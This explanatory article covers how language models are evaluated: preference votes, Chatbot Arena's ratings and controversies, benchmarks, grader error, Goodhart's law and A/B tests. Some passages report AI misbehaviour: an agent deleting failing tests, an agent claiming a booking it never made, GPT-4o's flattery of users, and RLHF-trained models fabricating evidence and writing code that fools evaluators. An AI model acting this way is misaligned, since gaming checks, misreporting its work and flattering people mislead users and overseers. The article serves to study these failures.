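# Evaluating Language Models by Preference Ratings and by Task Success in Deployment

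## Four ways to measure a language model

A language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that produces text in reply to a request. People use language models to write software, answer customers and draft documents, so developers and buyers need to know how good a model is. Four kinds of evidence are common: what people prefer, how the model scores on a fixed test, how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy, and whether its work for real users succeeds. Their results often conflict. Software engineering and customer support are good fields for studying these conflicts because their records show what happened to the work.

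One software bug can illustrate all four. Suppose a company's login page lets in anyone who leaves the password field empty. This example is adapted from *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. A programmer gives the bug to an agent, a language model that works in steps and uses tools such as a terminal. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools and instructions and runs its steps, and anyone who evaluates an agent evaluates the model and harness together. The agent reads the code, changes a few lines, and returns a patch with a short explanation.

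### One patch and four verdicts

A preference rating is a person's judgment of which of two outputs is better, or of how good a single output is. For example, the programmer might compare patches from two models and pick one. This takes a minute or so and covers qualities that are hard to test automatically, such as whether the explanation is clear or the change is larger than it needs to be. But the programmer can judge only what a quick reading reveals. If one patch blocks empty passwords but still admits a request with no password field, both patches may look fine.

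A test suite would catch that, provided someone had written the right test. One test submits an empty password, another submits none, and each passes only if the login page refuses entry. Older tests check that the patch has not broken anything else. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a fixed scoring method. Here the score is the share of bugs for which the model's patch passes every test. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a chain from a phenomenon to a task, a metric and a claim. Here the phenomenon is skill at repairing software, the task is to fix these particular bugs, and the metric is the share of patches that pass. The claim is whatever someone concludes from that number. Each link can be weak, since the bugs may be unusual, the tests may check too little, or the conclusion may go beyond what the score supports. NIST, the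 US standards agency, gives the example of a claim about mathematical reasoning that rests on a score for answering math problems.

The agent may also state that it is 90% sure its patch works. Calibration is the match between the confidence a model states and how often it is right. Measuring it takes many patches, because even a well-calibrated model will sometimes be wrong when it is 90% sure. About nine in ten of the patches it gives 90% confidence should work. Calibration is separate from skill, so a poor programmer that is right one time in five is still perfectly calibrated if it always states 20% confidence.

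Task success in deployment means that a model's work met the standard of the person or organisation that needed it, when real people used the model for their own purposes outside a test. For example, the programmer accepts the patch, the company releases it, and months later nobody has had to repair it. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe how the coding tool Cursor gathers such evidence. One measure, the "Keep Rate", is the fraction of the agent's proposed code that remains in the user's codebase after fixed intervals of time. Another uses a language model to judge from the user's next message whether the user was satisfied. Moving on to the next feature suggests satisfaction, while pasting in a stack trace (the error report a program prints when it crashes) suggests the opposite. This evidence arrives late, covers only the work that people chose to give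 the agent, and does not show how the patch that the programmer turned down would have performed.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

The company wants the hole in its login page closed for good, but it cannot wait months to see whether a fix lasts every time it chooses between models. It looks at user votes or test results instead. Each of these is a proxy, a quantity that people measure because the one that matters is hard to measure. The one that matters may only be slow or expensive to measure, or it may be impossible to observe directly. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) calls something an evaluator can observe directly a criterion, and something nobody can observe directly a construct. The share of a given set of 200 bugs that a model fixes is a criterion, while programming ability is a construct, so every measure of it is a proxy.

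Proxies tend to get worse with use. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical regularities break down when people use them for control. The usual modern version of Goodhart's law is that a measure loses its value once people aim at it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens, all of which can affect the login bug.

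Selection alone can make a score misleading, because the top-scoring model is likely to have been lucky as well as good. Suppose a model's score is its true quality plus random error, M = G + noise, and that quality and error are independent, follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and vary equally widely. If a model scores 20 points above average, the best estimate is that 10 points are quality and 10 are luck. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the regressional effect and note that it affects every inexact measure. The chosen model is still likely to be better than average, but by less than its score suggests.

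The extremal effect appears when optimisation pushes the proxy outside the range in which anyone checked it. Among ordinary answers, a longer explanation may go with a more careful fix, and users may rightly prefer it. Training a model hard on those preferences may make explanations so long that extra length no longer goes with more careful fixes. In the causal variety, someone changes the proxy without affecting the goal. For example, an agent that deletes the failing test raises the pass rate but leaves the login page open. The adversarial variety involves another party with its own aims, such as a vendor that trains its model on the benchmark's published bugs because buyers look at the score.

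How much harm it does to optimise for a measure depends on the error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same equation, M = G + error, under different assumptions. If the error is normally distributed, the law is very weak. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal has, meaning that extreme errors are more likely than equally extreme values of the goal, then among the highest scorers a higher score goes with lower quality. A trick that makes any test suite pass would be roughly this kind of error. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also defines the opposite extreme, in which the measure stays informative and the goal rises with it to its maximum. So when developers optimise for a measure, that is a reason to check it again, but not proof that it has failed.

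### Graders and their two kinds of error

A grader decides whether a model's work passes or fails. It can be a test suite, a person, or another language model, called a model judge. Code-based graders are fast, cheap and reproducible, as Anthropic notes, but they tend to reject valid work that takes an unexpected form. Model judges are better at grading open-ended work, but their judgments vary from run to run and need to be checked against human judgments. Human experts usually set the standard, but they are slow and expensive, and they also disagree with one another.

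A false fail is good work that a grader rejects. Anthropic describes a task that required a script but didn't specify where to save it, although the tests checked only one location. It also mentions a grader that marked 96.12 wrong because the expected answer was 96.124991…. A false pass is bad work that a grader accepts. If the test suite for the login bug checks only an empty password, a patch that still accepts a missing one will pass. An agent that books flights can end the conversation by announcing a reservation that isn't in the airline's database, and a grader that reads only the conversation may pass it.

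These errors distort the overall score in a predictable way. Let θ be the true success rate, a the share of bad work that the grader passes, and b the share of good work that it fails. Then

measured pass rate = θ(1 − b) + (1 − θ)a.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of correct ones, for which the formula reduces to 0.3 + 0.6θ.

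| True success rate | Measured pass rate |
|---|---|
| 20% | 42% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 84% |

Grading errors tend to raise a weak model's score, because most of its work is bad and some of that work passes, and to lower a strong model's score, because some of its good work fails. Suppose a grader passes 30% of bad patches and fails 10% of good ones. The errors cancel for a model with a true success rate of 75%, because out of 100 patches, 7.5 bad ones pass and 7.5 good ones fail. If both error rates are known, the true success rate is θ = (measured rate − a) / (1 − a − b), where a is the share of bad work that passes and b is the share of good work that fails. With this grader, a measured rate of 60% corresponds to a true rate of 50%. Estimating the error rates requires a sample that people have also graded, and the correction treats their verdicts as the truth.

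### Level, ranking and agreement item by item

A proxy can be accurate in three ways. It can match the actual success rate, rank models in the right order, and agree with the real outcome on each separate task. A proxy can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Suppose three models score 40, 60 and 80% on a benchmark, and their patches succeed in real use 20, 30 and 40% of the time. The benchmark ranks the models correctly but overstates their success rates by a factor of two. A buyer who only wants the best of the three can still use it. A manager who reads "80%" and cuts back on code review, expecting 20 bad patches in every hundred, will get 60. Halving the scores would correct the rates for these three models, but the same factor may not hold for the next one.

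Model rankings are often more reliable than scores. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls rankings the main scientific product of benchmarks because the order of models tends to carry over from one dataset to another, while the scores do not. The essay makes this claim more cautiously for language models, because a weaker model may have been trained on more material resembling the test.

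A grader's errors can also change the ranking of models if its error rates differ between them. If the rates are the same for every model and the grader is better than chance, the ranking stays the same and only the gaps shrink. With the judge in the table, a true lead of 10 points appears as 6. Suppose instead that model A fixes 50% of bugs and model B fixes 54%, and that the judge fails 10% of good patches from either. A writes more persuasive explanations, so the judge passes 30% of A's bad patches and 20% of B's. A then scores 60% and B about 58%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore treats scoring one model and comparing two as different tasks, each with its own checks, and warns that a modest leftover bias can produce a false winner when models are nearly tied.

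Requiring two graders to agree on each item is stricter than requiring their totals to match. If two graders each pass 60 of the same 100 patches and their verdicts are independent, they both pass the same patch in only 36 cases on average (100 × 0.6 × 0.6).

| | Grader 2 passes | Grader 2 fails |
|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 passes | 36 | 24 |
| Grader 1 fails | 24 | 16 |

The two pass rates are identical, but the graders give opposite verdicts on 48 patches. The same totals could occur with anywhere from 20 to 60 shared passes, so a report that a model judge "gives the same pass rate as our engineers" is little evidence that the judge recognises good patches, which is what a programmer needs to know when deciding whether to accept a particular patch. High agreement does not guarantee a correct ranking either, because a grader that matches the truth on 95 patches in 100 can still reverse the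 order of two models that are 2 points apart.

### A/B tests

Checking a proxy requires measuring what happens in real use. For a change to a live product, the standard method is the A/B test, in which the company randomly assigns users to the current version (control) or the changed one (treatment) and compares the outcomes. Because assignment is random, the groups should be otherwise alike, so a difference too large to be chance is an effect of the change. Without random assignment, a new agent might look better only because better programmers tried it first.

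Whoever runs an A/B test must choose what to measure. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a textbook on online experiments, calls this measure the overall evaluation criterion and gives active days per user as an example. A satisfaction rating or the Keep Rate could also be used. In *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, Jain describes tracking several such measures and checking whether they move consistently, which gives some protection against Goodhart's law. Cursor runs live experiments partly to catch output that looks correct to a grader but feels worse to the developer using it.

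The method is slow, since each test takes up a share of the users for days or weeks, and it can cover only versions that the company is willing to show them. Companies therefore look for an offline proxy, computed before any user sees the change, that predicts the test's result. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, breaks that prediction into three alignments. The behaviour that the proxy is built to predict must represent the outcome the company cares about. The scoring model must respond to real differences between candidate versions. And the test conversations, with the method of adding up their scores, must preserve the differences that appear among live users. Later steps can't correct an earlier fault. If the proxy is built to predict the wrong behaviour, for example, scoring that behaviour precisely doesn't help. The paper also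 separately counts wrong-direction calls, in which the proxy predicts a gain and the experiment shows a loss. For a company deciding whether to release a change, these are usually worse than misjudging the size of a gain.

### Who defines success

That Meta paper uses engagement as its outcome, and its scoring model predicts whether a user will come back for a new session within six hours. Coming back may be a fair sign of value for some products, but a programmer who returns after twenty minutes because the login page is still broken would also count as engaged.

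Every measure of task success involves a choice like this one. To measure whether "the fix is adopted and holds," someone has to specify how long it must hold, who must adopt it, and how to score a patch that closes the hole but locks out a few legitimate customers. The security team and the sales team may answer differently. The Keep Rate can also produce false passes, when bad code stays in place because nobody has opened the file since, and false fails, when good code is removed because the company drops the feature. Anthropic considers a task well made if two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict, and says the people closest to the product and its users are best placed to define success.

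A company's definition of task success can include preference. According to Anthropic, the video-editing company Descript judges its agent on whether it avoids breaking things, does what the user requested, and does it well. The last criterion is partly a matter of taste. In customer support, a company can check a database to confirm that a refund went through, but it has to ask the customer whether they felt fairly treated.

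Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured, so a measure too weak to support a broad claim may still support a narrow one. For example, a Keep Rate of 80% is strong evidence that programmers left most of the agent's code in place, but weaker evidence that the code was correct.

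## Chatbot Arena: ranking models by blind votes

The best-known preference rating for language models comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, later took the name LMArena, and is now a company called Arena. According to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026), every major AI lab uses the company's leaderboard.

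### From votes to ratings

A comparison, or "battle", starts when a visitor types a request, such as "Why does my login page accept an empty password?" Two models answer it, and the answers appear side by side without the models' names. The visitor picks the better answer, calls a tie or marks both as bad, and only then learns which models wrote them. Visitors can also choose two named models to compare, but Arena leaves those votes out of the public ranking. Some visitors try to identify a model by asking its name. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a filter that removes such conversations, which account for less than 4% of votes.

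A plain win rate would overrate a model that had met only weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also serves to rank players in sports and online games. It gives each language model one number, its rating R, and the gap between two ratings determines how often one should beat the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)).

If A's rating is 100 points above B's, the power of ten is 10^(−0.25), or about 0.56, so voters should prefer A in about 1/1.56, or 64%, of votes. A gap of 200 points corresponds to 76%, and 400 points to 91%.

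A computer finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win for each side. Suppose A wins 64 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 64 of 100 against C. The fit puts A 200 points above C and predicts that A would win 76% of votes against C, even if the two have never been compared. That prediction can fail if voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, perhaps because each model is good at something different. No three ratings can reproduce such votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critical study of the site, point out that the method also requires a chain of battles connecting every pair of models and an unbiased sample of votes.

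Only the differences between ratings matter, since adding 500 points to every model's rating would change no prediction. A rating of 1,300 therefore doesn't measure how often a model's answers are good enough to use, and two models can be 400 points apart even if both are poor.

### The case for votes

The questions and answers in a published benchmark can end up in a model's training data. Arena has no answer key to leak, and its visitors bring new requests every day. Nobody has to define a good answer in advance, so votes can cover a letter of apology or an explanation of a tax form as easily as an arithmetic problem. The voter usually wrote the request and knows what they wanted, while an outside grader has to guess. Even Singh and colleagues, who criticized Arena, said that large-scale evaluation by users can provide a valuable signal when done right.

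Some requests are repeats. Arena thins out heavily repeated prompts with a filter, which it strengthened in July 2025 and which removes about 10% of votes. A more serious limit is that people usually vote before they have used the answer, as with the two login patches.

### Length, formatting and style control

Voters tend to pick the longer answer. Huang, Wang and colleagues (*RSI Arena*, 2026) measured this in October 2026 with their own small arena. Ten AI agents, each running on a different frontier model, had six days to turn the same unfinished NVIDIA model into an assistant. Website visitors and attendees at COLM 2026, a research conference on language models, then compared the ten assistants with one another and with NVIDIA's finished version. They cast 1,685 votes, of which 1,291 passed checks such as whether the voter had time to read both answers. The exact figures may not carry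 over to Chatbot Arena, because the assistants were small models and the voters were probably more expert than Arena's.

When the two answers differed in length and the voter picked a winner, which happened 999 times, the longer one won 72% of the time. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Voters may have had good reason for some of these choices. The lowest-rated assistant, trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, gave answers of fewer than 150 characters 21% of the time, and replies that short often leave something out.

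Arena's remedy is style control, an adjustment that estimates from the votes how much length and formatting sway people, and then rates the models as if their answers matched in style. It adds four terms to the Bradley-Terry formula, here written in log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing):

log-odds that A wins = (R_A − R_B) × ln 10 / 400 + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄.

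Each z measures how far the two answers differ in one feature (length, headers, list items or bold text). For example, if one answer has 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the other has 100, the length difference is (300 − 100)/(300 + 100) = 0.5. The method then divides this by the typical spread across all battles. Each γ is the weight of the corresponding feature, estimated from the votes.

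In 2024 Arena published a weight of 0.249 for length. If two models are equally good and one answer is longer by one standard deviation, that weight gives the longer answer a 56% chance of winning, the same advantage as 43 rating points. The weights for lists, headers and bold text were each worth about 5 points or less. Huang and colleagues found larger weights among their own voters for list items (0.294) and bold text (0.223) than for length (0.169), although these estimates are rough because there were so few votes. In August 2025 Arena found that style affects votes differently when models search the web, and it removed its style adjustment from the search leaderboard while it studied the difference.

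Style control has been Arena's default since May 2025, and it can change which model ranks first. In the RSI Arena votes, NVIDIA's version led the best agent-trained assistant, GPT-6 Astra's, by 1,182 to 1,161. With style control they were level, at 1,094 and 1,095. The unadjusted rating is more useful to a company that wants to know which assistant people would choose as it stands. The adjusted rating is better for comparing what the assistants offer apart from presentation, but it may also remove credit for length that the answer needed. It adjusts for only four features, so a model keeps any advantage it gains from flattery or a confident tone.

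### What votes track

Huang and colleagues also ran their ten assistants through 12 benchmarks. For each benchmark, they measured how far an assistant had moved from the unfinished model's score towards that of NVIDIA's version, then took the median across benchmarks. This median had a rank correlation of 0.73 with human ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. WildBench, in which a model judge grades answers to chat requests, matched the human ratings most closely (0.95).

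Scores in competition mathematics hardly matched human ratings. The correlation was 0.10 for the AIME 2026 contest and −0.30 for another contest, HMMT. With only ten models, any correlation between about −0.65 and 0.65 could be due to chance, so the negative figure is not evidence that people dislike models that are good at mathematics.

The assistant that Muse Spark 1.3 trained did much better on AIME than in the human ratings. It scored 66.7% on AIME, against 21.7% for NVIDIA's version with its reasoning mode switched off, but came eighth of ten in the ratings. It had learned to reason at length before answering, and in 8.6% of its arena answers its reasoning reached the length limit, so the site had to prompt it for a final answer. This is a real fault for a person waiting for a reply, and the AIME score does not reflect it.

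The researchers then gave each agent the votes on its own assistant and three more days of training. Eight of the ten assistants closed some of the gap to NVIDIA's version in the style-controlled ratings. Benchmark scores barely changed, and the correlation between benchmark progress and ratings fell from 0.72 to 0.30 (both with style control). The median answer from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's assistant grew from 61 tokens to 508. That assistant gained 172 rating points on NVIDIA's version but only 4 percentage points in benchmark progress. Another assistant gained 98 points with answers of about the same length as before, so length was not "the only lever" on votes, as one agent had concluded.

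Higher ratings could also come with worse behaviour. The assistant trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 rating points, but its score on a test of harmful compliance, where lower is safer, rose from 2.6 to 24.5. The agents had extra training time as well as the votes, so the experiment can't show which caused any of these changes. But it shows that ratings can rise substantially without a matching rise in benchmark scores.

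For programming, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-IF*, looked for the mix of skills that best matches Arena's ratings. They took two existing sets of coding problems and added instructions that have nothing to do with whether the program works, such as a maximum line length or a format for comments. Test suites checked that the code worked, and other software checked that it obeyed the instructions. The researchers scored 31 models on both and combined the results:

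combined score = α × instruction following + (1 − α) × correctness.

They then compared this score with ratings based on more than 800,000 Arena votes about coding. On practical programming tasks, the score matched the ratings best with 40% of the weight on instruction following when measured by Pearson correlation, which reflects the size of the gaps between models. The best weight was 70% when measured by Spearman correlation, which considers only the models' order. Both mixes matched the ratings better than either skill alone. Of the two skills alone, instruction following matched the ratings better on practical tasks, and correctness matched them better on contest problems.

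The gap between 40% and 70% shows that these data determine the weights only loosely. The weights describe which models Arena's voters rate highly, not the share of voters who choose based on instruction following, and those voters never saw the test problems. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that people choosing between two pieces of code care whether the model did what they asked as well as whether the code runs.

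### How many votes a close comparison needs

Small differences between models take a surprising number of votes to detect. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule for comparing two models head to head. If voters prefer the better model with probability p, the margin is δ = p − 0.5, and the number of decisive votes needed is about

n = 2.63 / δ².

With that many votes, a standard test has a 90% chance of detecting the difference, and a 5% chance of reporting one when the models are equal. If a model wins 56% of the time, its margin is 0.06 and the comparison needs about 731 votes. Halving the margin quadruples the number of votes needed. Combining Lee's rule with the Bradley-Terry formula gives the number of votes needed to detect a given rating gap.

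| Rating gap | Expected win rate | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 64.0% | about 130 |
| 50 points | 57.1% | about 520 |
| 20 points | 52.9% | about 3,200 |
| 10 points | 51.4% | about 12,700 |

A leaderboard also compares two models using their battles with other models, so it doesn't need this many direct battles between them. But a 10-point gap between adjacent models is weak evidence that voters prefer the higher-ranked one unless each has many thousands of votes.

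Lee calls two models near-tied if the better one wins no more than 60% of decisive votes. Among 34 pairs on Chatbot Arena with at least 200 such votes, 6 (17.6%) were near-tied, and the typical one needed about 506 votes. Near-ties were more common on BigCodeArena, a similar site for programming where voters can run both programs before choosing. There, 27 of 66 pairs (41%) were near-tied, and the median requirement was about 1,364 votes. Lee attributes this to voters running the code, which shows them whether it works but leaves them to weigh readability, efficiency and appearance.

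The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the BigCodeArena figure includes pairs with as few as 10 decisive votes, too few to measure a margin well. The vote counts are also minimums, because Lee leaves out ties, which made up about 21% of votes in a typical near-tied pair on Chatbot Arena. If a few hundred votes show no clear winner, the models may be equal, or there may be too few votes to tell.

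### Llama 4 and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of models that anyone could download. The Llama 4 Maverick on Arena's leaderboard was a different version that Meta had customised to appeal to voters. The site's operators said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this version was customised. They published more than 2,000 of the battles, added the downloadable version to the site and promised to tighten their rules.

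Later that month Singh and colleagues published a much broader criticism, based on 2 million battles and 243 models. Several of them worked at Cohere, a company with its own models on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models seldom appeared in battles. Their main charge was that a few companies could test many unreleased versions of a model under code names and publish only the best-scoring one. They counted 27 such versions from Meta in March 2025, just before the Llama 4 release. Another 16 on the site's leaderboard for questions about images brought the total to 43. They found 10 from Google over three months, one from the start-up Reka, and none from any university.

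This kind of testing raises scores even when all the versions are equally good, because the company picks the luckiest one. This is an example of the regressional form of Goodhart's law. On average, the highest-rated of 27 equally good versions will be rated about two standard errors too high, where a standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a rating. After 1,000 decisive votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is about 11 points, so the winner's rating will be about 22 points too high. After 3,000 votes, it will be about 13 points too high.

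As a test, Singh and colleagues entered one Cohere model in Chatbot Arena twice under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

They also found that the site showed some companies' models far more often than others. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while no Reka model appeared in more than 3.3%. Companies whose models appear in more battles get more user requests to learn from. The researchers estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) had received 29.7% combined.

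To test how useful such data might be, they trained a model on different mixtures. Increasing the share of Arena data from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on a benchmark called Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited gains on other tasks. So a developer can train for the kinds of request that Arena's visitors make, even though there is no answer key to leak. They also found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 models without announcing it, while it officially listed 47 as retired. Removing models can break the chains of battles that the ratings depend on.

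LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any company could test as many versions as capacity allowed, that Cohere itself had tested nine since January, and that the rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It said it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. It also said that the two scores for Cohere's duplicate model were within each other's margins of error, and that Arena-Hard, which uses about 500 fixed prompts and a model judge, could not replace real votes.

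LMArena estimated that the selection effect produced a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the gain shrank towards zero as new votes came in. Singh and colleagues had reported much larger gains from simulations, but their figures were inconsistent. They gave about 100 points from 10 versions in a summary and about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text. LMArena objected that these figures depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions differed.

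LMArena was right about the simulations. Luck alone adds 10 or 20 points at these numbers of votes, and a gain of 50 or 100 requires versions that really differ in how much voters like them. The higher score then reflects a real preference, as LMArena argued. But the margins of error for Cohere's duplicates don't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes only its best score exploits chance differences within those margins. Although access was open in principle, the contest was unequal because a laboratory that enters one version competes against the best of 27.

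The rules on unreleased models did not prevent this either. In its March 2024 policy, LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, limited the public leaderboard to models that outsiders could use, so the scores of unreleased versions stayed private.

### Arena in 2026

In October 2026, Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, with annualised revenue above $100 million, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). The revenue comes from a paid evaluation service, which Arena sells in the industry whose products it ranks. Arena has separate leaderboards for text, code, documents, images and video. In June 2026 it added one for agents, which relies on signs of success or trouble during use.

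The company has changed many of its rules since the dispute. In July 2025 it began to give more weight to battles between models that are paired less often, to offset unequal sampling. In September 2025 it began to filter out people whose votes look arbitrary, and to label a score "preliminary" if the votes came from tests before release. Since May 2026 it has also counted votes from ordinary chats that it turns into battles. Those voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been chatting with, so Arena added a correction for each bias to the Bradley-Terry fit.

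Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), includes a public list of retired models, as Singh and colleagues had recommended. A company that gives the public early access to a model on Arena must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, which addresses what happened with Llama 4. But the policy omits Singh and colleagues' two main proposals, to publish the score of every version tested and to cap the number of versions. Companies may still test several unreleased versions, receive the results privately and withdraw any of them.

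The preliminary label lasts until a model has collected enough new votes after its release. If the highest-rated of 27 equally good versions is rated 22 points too high after 1,000 votes, another 2,000 votes of equal weight will reduce the excess to about 7 points. New votes won't remove an advantage that comes from appealing to voters' tastes, because the new voters are likely to share those tastes.

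## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: user approval as a training target

Developers use people's approval to train models as well as to rank them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. It tended to agree with users or flatter them, even when criticism would have been more useful. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

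OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April 2025 and a more detailed one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

### What changed, and what the tests showed

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Separate signals may reflect whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. The trained model's behavior depends on how much weight each signal has.

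In an invented example, the main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a signal based on user ratings scores them 0.5 and 0.8. If user ratings have 30% of the weight, the frank answer has the higher combined score, 0.71 to 0.66. At 50%, the flattering answer is ahead, 0.70 to 0.65. The order flips at 40%, although neither signal has changed.

The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory, and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believed the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably increased the shift toward sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not publish the weights, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem came from the thumbs data.

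Before the launch, offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on a count of them, so that count was a poor check on whether approval was the right target. This is an example of Goodhart's law. Users may also have liked the update for its other changes.

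The only warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, staff who try out each new model by hand. Some of them said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its launch tests measured it. It had to weigh a vague impression from a few employees against good scores and the approval of real users. It went with the scores and the users, and later described this as "the wrong call". The testers were right this time, but one incident isn't enough to establish how often such impressions are right.

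The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the problem was clear from early usage and feedback. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its launch rules so that problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, can block a launch even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test results are good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process, planned a trial phase for volunteers, and promised to give hands-on testing more weight.

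### Errors that raters miss

A refusal is easier to notice than a false claim in a fluent answer. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) estimated how much ten kinds of error lowered raters' scores. One group of paid raters checked 900 texts, most of them written by models, for these errors, and another group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusals lowered the score most. Factual errors and misstatements of material in the request lowered it much less.

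A poor first impression also affected the verdicts. When the researchers paired an answer with the wrong request, raters marked it as less factual, although its facts had not changed.

In a second experiment, hidden instructions made models write in either an authoritative or a cautious tone. The researchers checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves and compared their judgments with those of ordinary raters. The raters undercounted factual errors, especially in authoritative answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers in the models' normal tone, although the researchers found fewer, probably because the cautious answers were shorter.

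Answers that sounded more assertive also got higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show that tone raised the scores, since better answers may also sound more assertive. The models are long out of date, but the human raters took the shortcuts, so the findings may still apply.

### Training on approval

If raters accept some wrong answers, training on their ratings rewards those answers too. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of such training in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a second model to predict human ratings and use its predictions as the reward.

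The researchers trained small models on two tasks with known answers. In the first, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers tried two rewards for this task, one learned from people's judgments of such arguments and the other from Chatbot Arena votes. In the second task, the model wrote programs. The researchers had too few human ratings to learn a reward from, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. This imitated the student evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

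People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. In the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | False passes before training | False passes after |
|---|---|---|---|
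| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The false-pass rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so their rise means its wrong answers had become more convincing. If half of a model's answers are wrong and people judge the correct ones as before, a rise in the false-pass rate from 46.7% to 70.2% increases approval by about 12 percentage points, even though the number of correct answers stays the same.

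The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so the students relied more on their own tests. Its wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests a student wrote, while wrong programs from before training typically failed the first. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), but their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

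When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models got more answers right, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward, rather than the training method, caused the misleading errors. The models were weak by today's standards, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors.

### What flattering answers do to people's decisions

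Most requests for advice have no reference answer to grade replies against, but researchers can still compare how people rate a flattering reply with what they decide after reading it.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute where an online community had judged them wrong, then read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the community. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot over eight turns.

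Participants rated the flattering replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats, those with the flattering chatbot felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where willingness to repair the relationship fell by 21% and 28%. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who received the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received the flattering one.

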